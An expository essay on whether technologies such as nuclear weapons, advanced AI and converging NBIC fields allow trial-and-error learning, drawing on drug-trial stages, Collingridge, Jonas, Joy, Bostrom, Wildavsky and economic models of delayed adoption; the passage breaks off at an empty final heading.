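# Technologies That Allow No Trial Run, and the Case for Deliberating Before Deployment

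## What does it mean for a technology to allow no trial run?

People have made most technologies safe through trial and error. They built boilers, bridges and aeroplanes, limited the damage when some failed, worked out why, and corrected the design or the rules. A trial run is a more cautious form of trial and error, in which people use a technology in a limited way and watch for faults before deploying it fully.

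Some authors hold that certain technologies allow no trial run. Their examples include nuclear weapons, advanced AI and the converging technologies (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, as they combine and speed one another up). If a single error with such a technology could be permanent, or leave nobody to correct it, careful reasoning would have to come before use. Judging that argument requires knowing what a trial run normally provides, and medicine is a good example because drug developers split the trial into stages.

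### The staged testing of a drug

In *The Drug Development Process*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a sequence that begins in the laboratory and in animals, moves on to people, and continues after the drug goes on sale. Animal studies protect the first volunteers from obvious poisons and give researchers a basis for choosing the first doses, but they cannot replace studies in the human body, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research. Before anyone takes the drug, its developer must send the agency the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information and the study plan. The agency then has 30 days to let the trial start or place a hold on it.

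In Phase 1, between 20 and 100 people take the drug over several months while researchers vary the dose and look for acute side effects. If the drug is more harmful than animal tests suggested, the harm is limited to a few dozen closely watched people. Phase 2 includes up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. It is too small to show whether the drug works, but it adds safety data and helps researchers design the larger trial around the right question. Phase 3 follows 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years to test whether the drug works and to find harms too rare or too slow for the earlier phases to catch. If the study has a control group, researchers can distinguish the effects of the drug from those of the illness.

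Trials have to grow because small ones often miss rare reactions. A reaction that affects one patient in a thousand has about an 8 percent chance of appearing among 80 volunteers and about a 95 percent chance among 3,000. A trial of 3,000 will still miss a reaction that affects one in ten thousand about three times in four. So monitoring continues after approval, when far more people take the drug. Biotility's *drug development overview*, from the University of Florida, says that nobody can have complete safety information on the day of approval.

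The FDA also estimates that roughly 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass Phase 3. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through Phase 3. Some of the others are ineffective rather than dangerous, and the figures don't separate the two. Even so, the failure rate is sobering for anyone who hopes to replace trials with forethought, because informed people had looked at laboratory and animal data for every one of those drugs and judged it good enough to test in humans.

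*Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, an article on new technologies as experiments on society, identifies two features that make all this a trial and not simply a slow launch: close monitoring, without which nobody learns anything, and the ability to stop. Medicines are also easier to test because a drug mostly acts on one body at a time, so a trial with 3,000 patients amounts to 3,000 small copies of the later use. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) notes that the risks of technology are often collective instead. A reactor meltdown or an explosion at a chemical plant hits everyone nearby at once, and there is no obvious way to try it out on a small scale.

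### When trial and error works

The drug case suggests five conditions. Any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. The error is survivable, so that somebody remains to learn from it. Some of the builders of the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physics rules this out, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *Existential Risks* (2002), but had the worry been right there would have been no second test.
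2. The error shows up in time. The world had a little over fifty years of operating experience with nuclear energy when van de Poel wrote, and some of the waste needs safe storage for up to 10,000 years. That is half a percent of the trial.
3. Observers can trace the error to its cause. Planners who expect demand for electricity to rise build more power stations, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand rises. The forecast then looks correct. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), describe this loop, known as the hedging circle. Anyone caught inside it has trouble even seeing that there was a mistake.
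4. Somebody can reverse the error. Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive for mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal, and the work soon appeared in the open literature. A laboratory can destroy a virus stock, but nobody can unpublish a result.
5. The trial resembles later use. A few early motor cars on country roads gave no hint of smog, because smog takes a city full of them.

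When one condition fails, the others can partly limit the damage. A four-year drug trial will miss a harm that takes ten years to appear, which is a failure of timing, but doctors can then stop prescribing the drug, and patients who have not yet taken it are safe. It is more troubling when several conditions fail together, so that a harm appears only after the technology has spread everywhere and nobody can undo it.

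### Three claims that are easy to confuse

In the strictest sense, a technology allows no trial run if nobody can test it at all before using it, which is rarely the case. The first atomic bomb came close, because only a detonation could show by experiment whether it would ignite the atmosphere, but physicists could still calculate beforehand whether that was likely.

The speaker may instead mean that tests are possible but do not represent full use. Examples include the motor car and a four-year trial of a pill that patients will take for forty years. Such cases call for a better test, whether larger, longer or closer to real conditions. How far the test can be improved has to be found out for each technology.

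Developers can learn a great deal beforehand and still face a final step at which failure cannot be corrected. Good tests make that failure less likely, but not less harmful if it happens. A skydiver can inspect the canopy, practise the emergency drill and watch a hundred dummies land safely, but she would still not get a second attempt if her parachute failed on the day.

These claims need different answers. Pointing to useful tests refutes the claim that none exist, but it doesn't make the last step correctable. Even if the last step can't be corrected, experience before it may still be useful, and a small trial may teach at least as much as another decade of thinking.

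Irreversibility and inexperience are both matters of degree. Irreversibility includes steps that people could undo only at prohibitive cost, and what counts as prohibitive depends on who pays. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when there is only limited operating experience with it, and he admits that the line is hard to draw. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental, while Google's camera-equipped glasses are. Nuclear power falls on both sides of the line, because its reactors have a long record and its waste has a very short one. Novelty alone is not decisive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that societies have tended to manage risks better where they understand the mechanism of harm, even when the technology is new.

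### Existential risk

Whether an error is survivable depends on who has to survive it. When a parachute failure kills the jumper, the manufacturer may still learn a lot from it, and parachutes have a long history of trial and error that includes deaths. Bostrom makes the same observation about much larger disasters. He lists Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak, both world wars and the great epidemics among the events that shaped people's attitudes to risk through trial and error. These events were terrible, but most of humanity survived them.

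To mark off the cases where this stops being so, he sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal. By his definition, the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half matters as much as the first. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, distinguishes four classes:

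- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity;
- flawed realization, where it gets there in a way that is irremediably bad;
- subsequent ruination, where it gets there in good order and later developments destroy its prospects for good.

In three of the four, billions of people may still be alive and know exactly what went wrong, but be unable to undo it. An error can become a catastrophe of this kind either because people don't survive it or because they can't reverse it.

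Bostrom concludes that trial and error cannot be the approach to such risks: "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." This is close to a truism about the catastrophe itself, but it is too strong a claim about everything that leads up to it, because near misses and small accidents of the same kind are also errors, and people do learn from them. How much they learn is uncertain. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse (1988) set out to explain why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States despite close calls. They began by asking whether the country had protected itself or had just been lucky, either of which could explain the lack of a catastrophe.

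*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the definition sets the threshold needlessly high and places historic violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom does say that an endurable risk may be horrible and unacceptable, and he draws the line at whether recovery is possible, which is what matters for trial and error. But the objection is still useful, because existential risk is only the extreme case. A genocide is irreversible for the people it destroys, whatever the rest of the world learns from it, and a technology can rule out a fair trial run for those it harms without threatening the species.

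### The Collingridge dilemma

Most technologies that are hard to correct become entrenched but don't threaten anything so final. The British historian of science David Collingridge gave the standard account of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its bad effects to know what to change. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow".

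Collingridge's example was the car, as Marvin Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been simple to change the car's design or the rules for its use, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, the problems with leaded petrol or the effects of driving on social life. Today the harms are well known, but change is difficult because many other technologies have grown up around the car and would have to change with it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) see the same pattern in AI. They write in *Governing rapid technological change* that its risks are difficult to forecast until developers deploy it at scale, when regulation has become hard.

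Many later responses are attempts to gain this knowledge earlier. Anticipatory governance, for instance, is meant to build the capacity to manage a technology while intervention can still work, and under the precautionary principle, regulators should not wait for certainty about a serious harm before they act. Collingridge himself had little faith in prediction. He thought that people who decide about a new technology do so in ignorance, unable even to list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. His remedy was to choose decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, and the mistake does little damage and can soon be put right.

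In practice this means keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and avoiding large sunk costs. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs that Collingridge drew from cases such as nuclear power, system-built high-rise housing, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large unit size, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. All of these are visible in the plans, so a ministry can tell that a fault in a giant power station would take years and a great deal of money to fix, even if it can't predict what the fault will be.

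Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have put a price on monitoring the air for exhaust fumes. Future mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, in which case the money spent guarding against them is wasted. Croy also argues that under the complete ignorance Collingridge assumed, there is no reason to prefer the correctable path to any other. But Croy thinks ignorance is seldom that complete (people could foresee far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the car in 1908), and he would settle for developers pursuing some correctable options among others.

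Croy seems right that the remedy needs some prediction, but a rough one is enough. Deciding that correctability is worth its drawbacks requires judging roughly how bad the worst plausible mistakes could be, which is much easier than predicting what they will be. Croy's remarks about haste are harder for Collingridge to answer. Croy thinks that when time is short, as in the race to the moon or the search for a cure for AIDS, it can be just as reasonable to proceed in a less flexible way. Collingridge, however, counted competition among the things that narrow the options and make people less critical of the path they are on.

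His approach is a way to keep trial and error working, and it assumes that mistakes can be corrected, even if with difficulty. Genus and Stirling report that he advised avoiding decisions that cannot be taken in small steps. That advice is manageable when fifty modest power stations can replace one huge one, but it is much harder to follow when a technology spreads by itself once it exists, or when a rival is going to take the step anyway.

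## Why is trial and error said to fail for converging technologies?

Collingridge advised taking small steps that people can correct. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas believed that modern technology had largely stopped advancing this way. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), he compared technology with evolution. Evolution changes living things a little at a time and never puts everything at risk at once, so life can survive countless mistakes while the few changes that work persist. Large technological projects compress many such steps into a few huge ones, which removes the safety of going slowly.

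The comparison makes evolution look somewhat safer than it is. Bostrom cites an estimate that 99 percent of all species that ever lived are extinct, so small steps have protected life as a whole but very few individual species. Jonas's point still holds, because humanity is one species and he was asking whether it may bet its own existence.

### Large steps and their momentum

In the essay *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas described an older picture of human beings as endlessly resourceful but small beside the elements, so the elements could tolerate what people did to them. According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, he thought that people's power to act on the world now grows exponentially while their power to foresee the results tends to shrink, and that decisions that look small build on one another.

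Jonas worried most about a slow disaster brought on by rising production, consumption and population. He thought plain fear would mostly keep people from nuclear war, as Dinneen explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (2014). People can see a slow disaster coming and have time to learn from it, so trial and error fails only if the disaster gathers so much momentum that they can no longer stop it.

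For decisions under this kind of uncertainty, Jonas proposed giving "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He called the method a heuristics of fear, in which people learn from imagined disasters some of what they used to learn from accidents. People often find out what they value only when they see it threatened, and Jonas thought a threat imagined in enough detail could teach them the same thing. He considered it a duty to work out such scenarios and also to cultivate some fear of them, since hardly anyone naturally fears for people who will live long after their own death. He regarded the scenarios as at best probable, and used them to illustrate principles rather than to prove them.

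*Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (Gabriel, 2018), a sheet of extracts for students in Vienna, includes Jonas's argument about gambling with other people's interests. Jonas allowed that staking everything might sometimes be right to avert the greatest evil, but not merely to bring about the greatest good. He thought technology's great gambles had the second aim, because they seek steady improvement on what people already have. He therefore held as an axiom that neither the existence nor the essence of humanity may ever become "a stake in the hazards of action".

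Rescue and improvement are hard to tell apart in practice. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, among its dangerous technologies. Proponents might pump sulphate aerosols into the atmosphere as a last resort against global warming, which sounds like a rescue. But the aerosols might also cause drought, acid rain and ozone loss, which would make using them a gamble with everybody's climate. Jonas's exception could be read as allowing or excluding this use, and his axiom doesn't help much, because it sets no threshold for how likely a disaster has to be before it counts as a stake.

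### Errors that copy themselves

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, the computer scientist and Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might reproduce themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, while one robot can become many. His best-known example came from the engineer Eric Drexler, who had imagined artificial "bacteria" tough enough to crowd out real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem. If such replicators are possible, a single laboratory accident could leave no chance to learn from the mistake and try again.

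Joy knew runaway copying from 25 years of work on computer networks, where at worst it disabled a machine or brought down a network. He feared the same failure in the physical world, where nobody could restart the system. He also expected many more people to be able to cause it. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, at least for a time, but the new technologies might require only knowledge. Most of the developers were companies under competitive pressure, making things that people wanted to buy.

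Joy saw a sequence of small, sensible advances that add up to great power, rather than the few huge steps Jonas saw. That is arguably worse for a regulator, who could approve every advance on good evidence and never examine their combined effect. Joy also expected little warning. He thought a breakthrough in self-replication might come suddenly, whereas the last step to the first atomic bomb was so large and hard that nobody was likely to take it unawares.

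The Future of Humanity Institute gives a biological example. High lethality, high infectiousness and a long incubation period each occur in nature, but a pathogen that combined all three could cause a global catastrophe. Trial and error fails because of the incubation period, when people pass on the infection before anyone knows there is an outbreak to contain. The brief quotes a scenario by the American judge Richard Posner in which a terrorist infects several thousand people at airports with a modified smallpox virus. Each of them infects five or six others in the 12 to 14 days before symptoms appear, those people infect others in turn, and within a month more than 100 million people are infected.

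The timing in this scenario is doubtful, and whether an error spreads "before anyone notices" depends on details like this. Going from 5,000 cases to 100 million takes almost six rounds of infection at that rate, so each round could last only about five days to fit into a month. If each round took the full incubation period, it would take ten to twelve weeks. That would still be a catastrophe, but doctors would have seen the first symptoms about two months before the total reached 100 million, which is a long time to isolate people and start on a vaccine.

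Bostrom thought that responsible engineers could prevent accidental gray goo. They could avoid self-replication altogether, make the replicators depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them from working. He therefore worried more about people who would release replicators on purpose.

But a deliberate attack is a somewhat different problem from an error, and a better trial run would not have caught it. Bostrom replies that accident and intent are hard to separate in practice. Engineers can build nuclear reactors that cannot destroy the planet, but the same technology also gave states large arsenals on hair-trigger alert, which created a risk of accidental war.

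### Foresight instead of experience

Bostrom concludes from such cases that existential risks call for a proactive approach instead of trial and error, which he calls reactive. The proactive approach requires foresight about new kinds of threat and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and accept its moral drawbacks and economic costs. His later article on existential risk prevention gives another reason for caution. People may be badly confused about what is valuable, so it is very important to preserve their ability to find out and act on what they learn.

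The Future of Humanity Institute applies the same reasoning to synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence. It adds that nobody can calculate the probability of these disasters from past frequencies, so any estimate is partly speculation. It also warns that development may be fast, and that a government that waits until a technology is nearly ready may react too late. The bombing of Hiroshima came six years after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

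Still, some of the institute's own recommendations, such as early detection of new pathogens and investment in general-purpose vaccines and antivirals, are ways to limit damage after something has gone wrong. This sensible advice suggests that the reactive approach remains useful for errors that start small, even in fields where the worst error would be final.

Foresight is also only half of what Bostrom asks for. *The Invisible Future*, a reply to Joy, quotes Einstein's letter as calling for "watchfulness, and if necessary quick action" by the government, so a well-placed scientist did see something coming. People also predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, as Bostrom notes, but knowing about the danger in advance did not give either side a way to stop.

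### What was supposed to converge

None of these writers was discussing exactly the technologies later called "converging". A much more optimistic programme popularised that term. In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, both of the US National Science Foundation, edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report that grew out of a December 2001 workshop. They expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) to merge because all matter, living or not, has a common structure at the nanoscale. Scientists who could work at that scale would be able to combine genes, neurons, computer components and new materials.

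Roco and Bainbridge hoped for direct connections between brains and machines, longer healthy lives, better communication within groups and stronger national defence. They thought the century might end in world peace and universal prosperity. They wanted the US government to make converging technologies a national research priority, with the goal of improving human performance. They called for attention to ethical and social questions alongside rapid development, but did not ask for deliberation first.

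A group of experts convened by the European Commission replied in 2004 with *Converging Technologies: Shaping the Future of European Societies*, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur. The group defined converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge that enable one another in pursuit of a common goal. This definition leaves open which fields take part, and the group wanted to include the social sciences and humanities. It also means that people would decide what they wanted from convergence before funding it. The group preferred engineering *for* the mind, such as better tools for thinking, to engineering *of* the mind.

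Both groups were describing something they wanted to bring about, and critics have said that convergence was more a vision for attracting research money than an observed fact. In an early test of the idea, published in 2004, the philosopher Joachim Schummer studied co-authorship in nanotechnology journals and found largely separate disciplines that shared little more than the prefix "nano". Alan Porter and Jan Youtie reached a milder conclusion in 2009 by studying the references in nanotechnology papers. They found that nanotechnology researchers drew on many fields, and increasingly so, but that the same was true in much of the rest of science.

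Both studies are old, and both cover one of the four fields. Since then, the most obvious merging has come from computing. For example, biologists use machine learning to predict the shapes of proteins and design new ones. This looks more like one field supplying tools to the others than four fields merging at the nanoscale. It is enough to make some of the worries about convergence real, but the original explanation of why convergence would happen has not held up very well.

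### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People can learn from an error only if somebody survives it, notices it in time and is able to correct it.
2. Some powerful technologies could produce an error that nobody survives or nobody can reverse.
3. Such an error could spread before anyone noticed it.
4. Convergence makes errors of this kind more likely, or harder to catch.
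5. Smaller trials and earlier accidents cannot teach people enough to avoid the error.
6. Careful reasoning before use can.

Therefore, people should reason carefully about these technologies first and deploy them only afterwards.

Joy and Bostrom are fairly explicit about the danger of irreversible and fast-spreading errors. They say much less about why small trials would fail and why reasoning would succeed. The case for deliberation needs both claims, because even if trial and error fails, deliberation may not do better.

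The best supported of the substantive premises is that some errors would be final. An all-out nuclear war might have been such an error, but Bostrom does not count a smaller nuclear exchange, for instance between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk. The premise applies to particular uses of a technology at a particular scale, not to nuclear technology or biotechnology as a whole.

The claim that harm spreads undetected is true of a pathogen with a long incubation period, but not of Jonas's slow ecological disaster, which people can watch for decades. How long a technology's harm goes unnoticed also depends on monitoring, which can improve. In some cases the argument doesn't need the claim about undetected spread, because trial and error also fails when people can't reverse an error they have noticed.

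### What convergence adds

Convergence makes testing harder. Four fields can combine in 11 ways (six pairs, four sets of three, and all four together), and specialists who test only within their own field miss all of them. Suppose a brain implant has a coating made from a new nanomaterial and software that adapts to the patient. Separate specialists may approve the coating, the electrodes and the code without anyone checking whether the software slowly learns to drive the electrodes in a way that damages the coating. Most combinations will be harmless, and a good regulator can test the whole implant, but somebody has to notice that the combination needs its own test.

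Convergence can also help tools to spread. Joy's concern about knowledge-enabled destruction depends on cheap computing and laboratory methods being available outside large institutions. The Future of Humanity Institute makes a similar point about home fabricators, small machines that might one day build products with atomic precision. Their owners could bypass the controls that governments now place on factories. A trial run is of limited use if the organisation that runs it can't stop others from using the technology without one.

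Convergence may also shorten the interval between invention and wide use, if advances in one field speed up another. If a harm takes ten years to appear and developers replace a product every two years, the fifth version will have been on sale for two years by the time anyone sees the harm from the first, so people will still learn from it, but about a product that is no longer sold.

Convergence does not itself make a technology irreversible. A single technology can be irreversible on its own, as nuclear weapons are, and the institute's own list includes geoengineering, which does not require merging nanotechnology with cognitive science. Many converging products are also easy to withdraw. For example, a manufacturer can recall a faulty glucose sensor that sends readings to a phone. "Converging technologies" is therefore a poor name for the class the argument is about, which consists of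 technologies, converging or not, that could cause an error people cannot correct.

### Learning before the final error

The argument depends mostly on the premise that small trials teach too little, which is easy to accept by mistake. The fact that nobody can learn from human extinction doesn't mean that near misses and smaller accidents teach nothing before it happens.

Bostrom himself gives a counterexample in a footnote. Small meteors that hit the Earth help scientists estimate the probability of an impact large enough to destroy our species. He adds, rightly, that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent, but people can create one for some of them. An engineer who wants replicators to depend on a rare chemical can build a harmless version, withhold the chemical and see whether it stops replicating. If it doesn't, she has learned from a mistake that hurt nobody.

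Still, a dangerous replicator might behave differently from a harmless one. The argument that humanity gets only one try at superintelligent AI similarly depends on the claim that the systems people can safely test differ decisively from the one that matters. That may be true, but it needs evidence specific to that technology. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, by contrast, defended trial and error, arguing that societies become safer mainly through small mistakes and that preventing those mistakes is therefore itself dangerous.

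### How likely the error has to be

A risk that allows no second chance can also be negligible. Some builders of the atomic bomb feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, which would have been irreversible but was physically impossible. Bostrom still counts this as an existential risk at the time, because people must decide using the best probability they can assign with the knowledge they have. On his view, a better calculation can eliminate a risk without any change in the world.

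A calculation by the Future of Humanity Institute shows how strongly the expected loss from a catastrophe depends on its probability. It takes world output of $70 trillion a year, assumes no growth and discounts the future at 3 percent, which makes all future output worth more than $2,000 trillion today. If a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of this value and has a 10 percent chance of occurring over a century, spread evenly at about one in a thousand each year, the expected loss is at least $200 billion a year. If the chance were one in a billion each year, the expected loss would be $200,000 a year, which would fund little safety work.

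The 10 percent figure comes from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who put the chance of a technological catastrophe within a century above that level. They were knowledgeable, but people who attend such conferences are probably more worried than most, and nobody could check their estimate against a record.

Someone who cares about future generations may not accept that a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is negligible. The brief quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's figure of some 500 trillion people yet to come, and a billionth of that is half a million lives. But at this scale almost everything matters. Holding back a technology might also carry a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction if the technology would have helped to stop a pandemic. When both deploying a technology and holding it back carry such tiny risks, "there is no second chance" no longer settles the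 decision. Jonas's axiom has the same problem if people read it as forbidding any risk at all.

### Whether reasoning does better

The remaining premise is that careful thought beforehand can do what small trials cannot. Joy ended by calling for "more thinking up front", and his own essay shows how hard that is. He thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, the machines behind the gray goo scenario, was quite likely within 20 years. As of 2026, nobody has built one. This doesn't prove that assemblers are impossible, and a warning can be worth giving even if the danger never arrives. But a government that had organised its research policy around Joy's timetable would have put a lot of effort into preparing for assemblers too early. Nordmann later criticised this habit of treating an imagined technology as though it were already on its way.

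Joy's experience as an engineer also counts against relying on thought alone. He wrote that he had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable without succeeding, and that people tend to overestimate their design abilities. He meant this as a reason for caution about building powerful machines, but it applies just as well to planning how to make such machines safe without testing them.

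## Is it safer to learn by trying or by waiting?

The best-known case for trying comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he attacked a rule he called "trial without error", which forbids trying anything new until people can show that it will do no harm. People can rarely show that about anything really new, so the rule would block most new things, including those that would remove an existing danger.

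Before vaccination, doctors protected healthy people from smallpox by deliberately infecting them with a small amount of it. This killed roughly one or two patients in a hundred, while natural smallpox killed perhaps one in five of those who caught it. Banning the practice would have prevented the deaths that people blamed on doctors, but it would have caused a larger number of deaths from natural smallpox, which people would have seen as bad luck.

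Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory set out Wildavsky's broader argument in *Searching for Safety*, his Cato Institute review of the book. Wildavsky held that the activities that make a society rich are hard to separate from the risky ones, and that people in rich societies live longer and have fewer injuries at work. Accidents are part of how those societies became rich and safe, so a regulator who prevents every small one may leave people poorer and less safe.

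Katzman accepted this on average but doubted that it holds for each further step. Utah was poorer than Nevada, yet its people lived much longer. He also found a tension in Wildavsky's account of medicine, which credited falling death rates mostly to better food, housing, sanitation and detergents, and rather little to medical technology. But if new drugs contributed little, then slow drug testing causes few deaths, which weakens a standard complaint against it.

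The rest of Wildavsky's case concerns resilience, the ability to recover from harm that nobody predicted. He contrasted it with anticipation, which means predicting a particular danger and preventing it. Anticipation depends on the prediction being right. Defences against Joy's molecular assemblers would have been useless against a new coronavirus, whereas hospitals, laboratories and savings help in almost any disaster. Wildavsky therefore usually favoured resilience.

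He allowed exceptions. People should prevent a danger if they can predict it reliably and know a remedy that does little harm itself, as with vaccination against a known disease. Katzman similarly argued that prevention is worthwhile for familiar technologies, while a general capacity to respond may be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones. This is a problem for anyone worried about existential risk, because the technologies they fear most are unfamiliar, and anticipation works worst for those.

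But resilience depends on having survivors. A city can recover from an earthquake because most of its people are alive and other cities can send help. The historical record doesn't settle the matter, since only societies that survived their technologies have life expectancies to compare. Katzman imagined pessimists objecting that it was too early to judge nuclear weapons, engineered microorganisms and chlorofluorocarbons. He answered that nobody can disprove such fears, but that advanced societies have abolished plague and famine. That is good evidence about technologies whose accidents were small enough to learn from, but weak evidence about those whose accidents might be too large.

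### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in one paper, and Claude Henry in another, showed that a positive expected value is not enough to justify an irreversible step. If people expect to learn more later, taking the step now gives up the chance to act on what they learn. The value of that chance is called option value, and it counts even for someone who is not averse to risk.

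Suppose a technology is worth +100 with probability 0.9 and −300 with probability 0.1, and the harm is irreversible. People can deploy it now or wait one period, and they multiply payoffs that arrive a period later by 0.95. They could also run a contained trial that reveals which outcome would occur. For simplicity, the trial itself brings no gains.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
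| Deploy now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 | 60 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 | 85.5 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0.95 × 60 | 57 |
| Contained trial that does 30 of harm in the bad case | 85.5 − 0.1 × 30 | 82.5 |
| Trial that does the full 300 of harm in the bad case | 85.5 − 0.1 × 300 | 55.5 |

Deploying now is a good bet by ordinary standards, but waiting is better if it reveals whether the bad case is true. People who wait can then drop the technology in that case, which avoids an expected loss of 30, while the delay reduces the expected benefit by only 4.5. If waiting teaches them nothing, they make the same bet one period later, and its expected value is 3 lower.

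Waiting is better than deploying now if it has more than about a 10.5 percent chance of revealing the truth, even if it otherwise reveals nothing. This is mainly because the harm is irreversible. If people could undo the harm completely at a loss of 30, deploying now would be worth 87, slightly more than waiting. Waiting would be better only if undoing the harm meant a loss of more than 45.

The trial does nearly as well as an informative wait, and it is the better choice unless the wait has about a 90 percent chance of revealing the truth. This is the strongest point in Wildavsky's favour, because trials often reveal things that years of thought do not. But the trial's advantage depends on the harm staying small. The trial that does the full 300 of harm is the worst choice in the table, worse than deploying at once, because people suffer the whole disaster and also get the gains later.

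Whether it is safer to try a technology or to wait depends on how much people would learn without using it and how much harm a small use could do.

### What delay costs

With a discount factor of 0.95, each period of delay reduces the value of the outcome by only 5%. People could wait up to seven periods to learn the truth and still do better than by deploying at once (62.9 against 60 at seven periods). If periods are years, that is a long time to spend on research.

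Wildavsky would say the example leaves out the dangers people already live with. Suppose the technology would also remove an existing hazard that keeps doing harm while everyone waits. If that harm exceeds 25.5 in one period, deploying now is better, even though waiting would reveal the truth.

Some delays also destroy the gains. A treatment for a fast epidemic may be of little use a year later, because most of the people it would have helped will have died or recovered. In this example, if one period of delay destroys more than a third of the gains, waiting is the worse choice however much we learn by waiting. Most consumer products, such as a somewhat better phone, can wait.

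People easily overlook the harm caused by delay because they can't name its victims. But not every benefit that comes late should count as part of that harm. If a safer version of the technology arrives during the wait, people would have regretted adopting the first one.

### If time alone reveals the danger

The example stipulates what people learn. Several economists have modeled how that learning happens as AI is adopted, and their recommendations differ mostly because they make different assumptions about it.

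Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a new technology's risks from the passage of time. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and each may be unable to switch back.

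Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year makes it less likely. The odds of a disaster shrink by a factor of e^(−λt) after t quiet years, where λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if there were one. A planner should let a sector switch when

gain per year from switching > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck,

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. As μ falls, the right-hand side shrinks and more sectors pass the test, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption therefore starts slowly and accelerates once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

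In one numerical example, the new technology starts with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Half of the affected sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

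If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The formula then puts only about 5 percent of sectors on the new technology after 20 years and about 30 percent after 40. A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because damage rises with capability, which makes the eventual disaster larger, and because a year's delay gives up a smaller share of the technology's total value. With a discount rate of 4 percent, one year's output is 1.4 percent of the present value of all the slower-growing technology's future output, but only 0.2 percent for the faster one.

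Two further assumptions reduce the losses from waiting. The first is that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it, although engineers usually improve products partly by watching customers use them. The second is that the two technologies start at equal quality, so on the first day nobody gains by switching. These simplifications are reasonable, but they make the figures of 40 and 60 years illustrations rather than forecasts.

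The assumption about learning matters even more. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster arrives on the same schedule whether one sector or every sector uses the technology, so people can find out about it without adopting anything. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in use everywhere. That is plausible for fraud or disinformation, where some use already exists to learn from. It is less plausible when nobody uses the technology at all, and they themselves suggest that adopting it in a few sectors as an experiment might be worthwhile.

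They also find that private companies would adopt the technology too early, because a company bears only part of the damage. Sectors may even adopt it in the wrong order. A social media platform can profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so one of the most dangerous sectors might be among the first to switch. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but setting those taxes requires a great deal of information. A cruder alternative is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a fixed date and leave the others free to adopt it.

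### If only use reveals the danger

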